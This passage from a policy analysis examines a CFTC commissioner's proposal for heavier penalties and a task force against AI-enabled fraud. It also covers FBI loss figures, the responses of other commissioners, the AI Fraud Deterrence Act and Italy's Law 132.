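### A task force and better surveillance

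Besides larger fines, Johnson proposed an AI Fraud Task Force to improve detection. She first proposed it in May 2024, and in December she also asked for more resources and better surveillance. At Davos in January 2025, she said that the enforcement division should set up the task force and that people with experience of AI-based fraud should lead it. She also wanted more money to train supervisory staff and to detect schemes that use AI to find victims.

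This part of her programme has better support than the penalties. In the first hypothetical, raising the chance of paying from 10% to 20% would halve the break-even fine to $5 million, and the research suggests that offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Investigators who know how voice cloning works might also trace a scam before the money disappears, which would improve the chance of collecting. They would still struggle to recover money from a gang in a country that does not cooperate.

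The CFTC then moved in the other direction. On 4 February 2025, 15 days after the Davos speech, Pham merged the enforcement division's nine task forces into two, one for complex fraud and one for retail fraud and general enforcement. The reorganisation eliminated the Cybersecurity and Emerging Technologies Task Force, as Wheeler noted. That task force was probably the closest thing the agency had to what Johnson wanted. The retail fraud team could still take deepfake cases.

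In 2026 CFTC chairman Michael Selig said the agency was building AI to police markets, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. Such a system could help find manipulation such as spoofing, which leaves a pattern in the record of orders and trades. It would be less useful against fake funds that never place an order on an exchange. The CFTC relies more on complaints from victims, tips from insiders and information from banks to find those.

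### How much AI-enabled fraud costs

The FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in its report for 2025. It received 22,364, with reported losses of $893.3 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all internet crime that year. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

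These figures count losses that people reported to the FBI, whether or not a court or investigator confirmed them. They cover many kinds of internet crime, including some that the CFTC has no power to punish. The true figure could be much higher, because many victims never complain and others don't realise that AI was involved. The FBI warned that its AI figures may be too low, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* quotes the FBI's view that synthetic content is "increasingly difficult to detect". But the complaints that refer to AI may include some AI washing.

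The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This does not show that AI makes a given fraud more costly, because most of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI, at about $118,000 per complaint. The FBI's count also covers only one year, so it cannot show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing.

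## How did others respond, and what came of it?

No other commissioner is known to have replied publicly to Johnson's proposal, and the CFTC does not appear to have adopted it. Law firms and the trade press mostly reported what she said. Lawmakers in the United States and Italy took up a similar idea, punishing some crimes more severely when the offender uses AI, but there is no evidence that Johnson inspired either group.

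### The other commissioners

Of Johnson's four colleagues in 2024, Chairman Rostin Behnam and Christy Goldsmith Romero were Democrats like her, and Caroline Pham and Summer Mersinger were Republicans. The three Democrats could have adopted a penalty policy without Republican votes.

Pham could have responded on 2 May 2024, when she addressed the Technology Advisory Committee meeting for which Johnson wrote her firmest version of the proposal. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham before the Technology Advisory Committee*, Pham (2024) pointed out that financial firms had used forms of AI for years under regulators' supervision. She suggested building on the firms' existing controls, especially model risk management, which means checking that a firm's models work and limiting the damage when they don't. She did not mention penalties, but this was not opposition to Johnson,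 since someone could be content with the existing controls on banks and brokers and still want larger fines for deepfake scams.

Behnam's remarks of 5 December 2024 were not a reply to Johnson, although she asked for a formal penalty policy the same day. *Statement of Chairman Rostin Behnam on the Staff Advisory* (Behnam, 2024) called that day's staff advisory on AI "a measured first step" and an example of the agency's technology-neutral approach. The advisory was guidance for regulated firms, and Behnam did not discuss fines. He also praised the work of a staff AI task force he had created. It gathered information from trading firms, technology companies and other regulators, whereas Johnson wanted a task force that would investigate fraud.

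Goldsmith Romero came closest to Johnson's view. She had called for stricter penalties for repeat offenders and for violations of anti-money-laundering laws, according to the CFTC's announcement of her departure (2025), so she accepted that some kinds of misconduct should be punished more heavily. But her position does not imply support for heightened penalties for AI-enabled fraud, because repeat offenders can be punished more for ignoring an earlier sanction, whatever tools they used. Mersinger is not known to have commented on the idea.

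The same announcement credits Goldsmith Romero with changing the CFTC's routine practice of letting every defendant settle without admitting misconduct. If that is right, a single commissioner could change enforcement practice without a new rule, though departure announcements tend to give generous credit to the person leaving. Johnson did not win a comparable change. We can't tell why from her colleagues' public silence, because they could have supported or rejected her idea in closed meetings.

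### The request for comment and the staff advisory

CFTC staff published a request for public comment on AI on 25 January 2024 and received 26 responses. The consultation did not test Johnson's proposal, because the request came out about a month before she first proposed the penalties.

*240423 Chamber Comments Artificial Intelligence CFTC* (2024), a response from the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, urged the agency to focus on outcomes and risks rather than on the technology itself. It also warned against adopting a definition of AI, because a broad definition could cover software that does not carry the same risks and a narrow one would soon be out of date. A heightened penalty for AI-enabled fraud would raise the same problem of definition. But the Chamber was writing about rules for legitimate businesses and did not discuss penalties for fraudsters, so its letter is not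 evidence that business opposed Johnson.

The consultation led to the staff advisory of December 2024. Four CFTC divisions issued it, not including the enforcement division, which recommends fines. The advisory created no new duties, as the law firm K&L Gates explained in *CFTC Staff Takes A "Measured First Step" In Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Staff listed ways regulated firms might use AI and reminded them which existing rules would apply. For example, an exchange may use AI to look for abusive trading but still needs enough compliance staff. A broker that uses AI to track customers' money must still follow the rules on keeping that money separate, and a clearinghouse must tell the CFTC before making important changes to an automated system.

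None of this would matter much to someone running a fake Bitcoin fund, who has no licence or compliance department. The advisory did not settle the question of penalties. K&L Gates thought AI would remain a priority under the new administration and that further guidance or rules might follow.

Commentators who noticed Johnson's request mostly reported it without evaluating it. K&L Gates summarised her call for a formal policy of enhanced penalties in one sentence of its note and did not say whether the policy would be lawful, useful or fair. In the trade publication FOW, *CFTC commissioner calls for artificial intelligence fraud task force* (Khasawneh, 2024) led with the task force instead. The lack of criticism is weak evidence of support, because law firms write these notes to tell clients about their obligations, and a proposal from one commissioner, made weeks before a change of administration,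 did not create any.

### A commission with one member

The commissioners Johnson would have had to persuade soon left the agency. Behnam left in February 2025, Goldsmith Romero and Mersinger in May, and Johnson herself in September. Pham then ran the agency alone until 22 December, when Michael Selig replaced her as chairman, according to Paul, Weiss. Selig has been the only commissioner since.

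The Commodity Exchange Act lets the remaining commissioners use all the Commission's powers when seats are empty, so Selig could announce a penalty policy alone. The vacancies therefore do not explain why the proposal went no further. Selig has shown no public sign of wanting such a policy. In January 2026 he ordered a review of the agency's rules and said he wanted "the minimum effective dose of regulation". A new rule about AI would be hard to reconcile with that aim, but larger fines for fraud might be compatible with it, because both Pham and Selig have said the agency should concentrate on fraud and manipulation.

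The enforcement division did recognise the kind of fraud that worried Johnson. On 31 March 2026 its director, David Miller, announced five priorities in a speech at New York University's law school:

- insider trading
- market manipulation
- disruptive trading, such as spoofing
- retail fraud
- wilful violations of money-laundering and customer-identification rules

Miller counted pig butchering and impersonation as retail fraud and warned that such schemes increasingly use "AI-created images and videos". He said a large task force was working on retail fraud. In its account of his speech, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell mentions AI as one of the fraudsters' methods, alongside social media and counterfeit banking apps, but not as a reason for a larger fine.

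Miller's list may still help a CFTC lawyer who wants a heightened penalty, if staff still apply the "mission and priorities" factor that Johnson quoted. But making retail fraud a priority would also support a larger fine for a scheme that used ordinary telephone calls, so the larger fine would not be a heightened penalty for using AI.

Selig's own remarks on AI have mostly been about its legitimate use. In August 2026 the CFTC's new Innovation Advisory Committee brought together people from the crypto, technology and traditional finance industries at its first meeting. The agenda included AI, crypto assets and prediction markets, according to Cooley's *CFTC’s Innovation Advisory Committee Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026). The agency's Innovation Task Force also organised the Frontier Forum Series, a set of public roundtables on financial technology (CFTC, 2026).

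In October Selig turned to "agentic finance", in which AI agents carry out financial tasks such as trading with little human involvement. He promised a "grounded" approach that would consider the risks and asked the industry for advice, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. Overseeing these agents is largely a different problem from the deliberate deception that Johnson wanted to punish.

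John Lothian News reported that Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, argued that the most advanced AI models favour defenders, who can scan their own code for weaknesses before they release it. He was not replying to Johnson. He may be right about hacking, but scanning code would not protect a pensioner who receives a call from a cloned voice.

On 12 November 2026, President Trump nominated Nathan Anonick, a Republican, and Matthew Rowland, a Democrat, as CFTC commissioners. Rowland once worked on Johnson's staff (Almazora 2026, *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission seats*), but that does not show he shares her view of penalties.

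Trump nominated Johnson to the SEC on the same day. The Senate Banking Committee approved her nomination 24 to 0 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Banking Committee Advances Johnson, Levine to Full Senate Vote* (2026). The full Senate has to confirm her before the new Congress meets in January. At the SEC she would work under a different statute with its own limits on fines and would again need other commissioners' votes.

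### The AI Fraud Deterrence Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the AI Fraud Deterrence Act as H.R. 6306 on 25 November 2025. An earlier bill from 2024 had lapsed when the previous Congress ended. The new bill would change criminal law, which the Justice Department enforces, but not the CFTC's civil fines.

A press report that Lieu's office posted, *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive* (2025), said the bill would raise the maximum fines and prison terms. The text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025) raises the fines but not the maximum prison terms. For each crime it covers, the maximum prison sentence for using AI is no higher than the one already in title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code.

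| Crime | Maximum prison term, now and under the bill | Maximum fine for an individual now | Maximum fine under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail or wire fraud | 20 years | $250,000 | $1 million if AI assisted |
| Mail or wire fraud that affects a bank or involves disaster aid | 30 years | $1 million | $2 million, with or without AI |
| Bank fraud | 30 years | $1 million | $2 million if AI assisted |
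| Money laundering | 20 years | $500,000 or twice the sum involved | $1 million or three times the sum involved if AI assisted |
| Money laundering in an undercover operation | 20 years | $250,000 | No change |
| Impersonating a federal official | 3 years | $250,000 | $1 million if AI assisted |

For wire fraud that doesn't involve a bank or disaster aid, the bill would raise the maximum fine only where both the offender's gain and the victims' loss are below $500,000. For most federal crimes, a court can already fine an offender up to twice the gain or twice the loss if that is more than the fixed maximum. If a man used a cloned voice to steal $100,000 by wire fraud, the bill would raise his maximum fine from $250,000 to $1 million. If he stole $2 million, the court could already fine him up to $4 million, so the bill wouldn't change the maximum.

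The increased fine for money laundering would affect large cases too. If a launderer used AI to move $2 million, the maximum fine would rise from $4 million to $6 million.

The bill leaves unclear which maximum sentence applies when a fraudster uses AI against a bank. Wire fraud that affects a bank already carries up to 30 years in prison, and the bill would add a provision that wire fraud committed with the assistance of AI carries up to 20. Prosecutors would argue that the 30-year limit still applies, but a defence lawyer could reply that Congress had set a lower one for AI.

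Lieu and Dunn supplied penalty amounts and a definition of AI, both of which Johnson left out. They borrowed the definition from a 2020 law that covers machine-based systems able to make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Congress wrote it before generative AI became widely used, and it does not mention creating audio or video. Prosecutors could argue that a voice-cloning program works by prediction, but the bill would be clearer if its definition explicitly included such programs.

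The bill is also broader than Johnson's proposal. It applies to crimes committed "with the assistance of" AI and does not require that AI made the crime worse, so it might cover a fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct spelling. The bill raises only maximum penalties, so a judge could still impose a small fine. It does not direct the US Sentencing Commission to recommend longer sentences for using AI.

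Nothing in the bill connects it to Johnson. Its findings cite the impersonation of government officials, including calls that used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice. The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Lieu introduced it. It will lapse, as its predecessor did, if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Italy's law

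Italy has gone further than the United States by putting AI-specific penalties into force. Article 26 of its Law 132 of 23 September 2025 punishes market manipulation committed using AI with two to seven years in prison and a fine of €25,000 to €6 million. The penalty for ordinary market manipulation is one to six years in prison and a fine of €20,000 to €5 million.

That looks like a modest increase, but in 2005 Italy doubled many of the criminal penalties in its financial code. If the doubling still applies to ordinary manipulation, the maximum sentence without AI is 12 years, and the new provision could reduce the sentence for a manipulator who used AI.

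The same article of Law 132 contains a general aggravating circumstance that is closer to Johnson's idea. It allows a heavier sentence for any crime committed with AI if the AI was an insidious means, made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend against the crime, or made the consequences worse. Johnson's test of May 2024 likewise depended on what the AI had added to the offence. The provision on market manipulation has no such condition, so a trader who used AI could fall under it even if a conventional program would have moved the price just as far.
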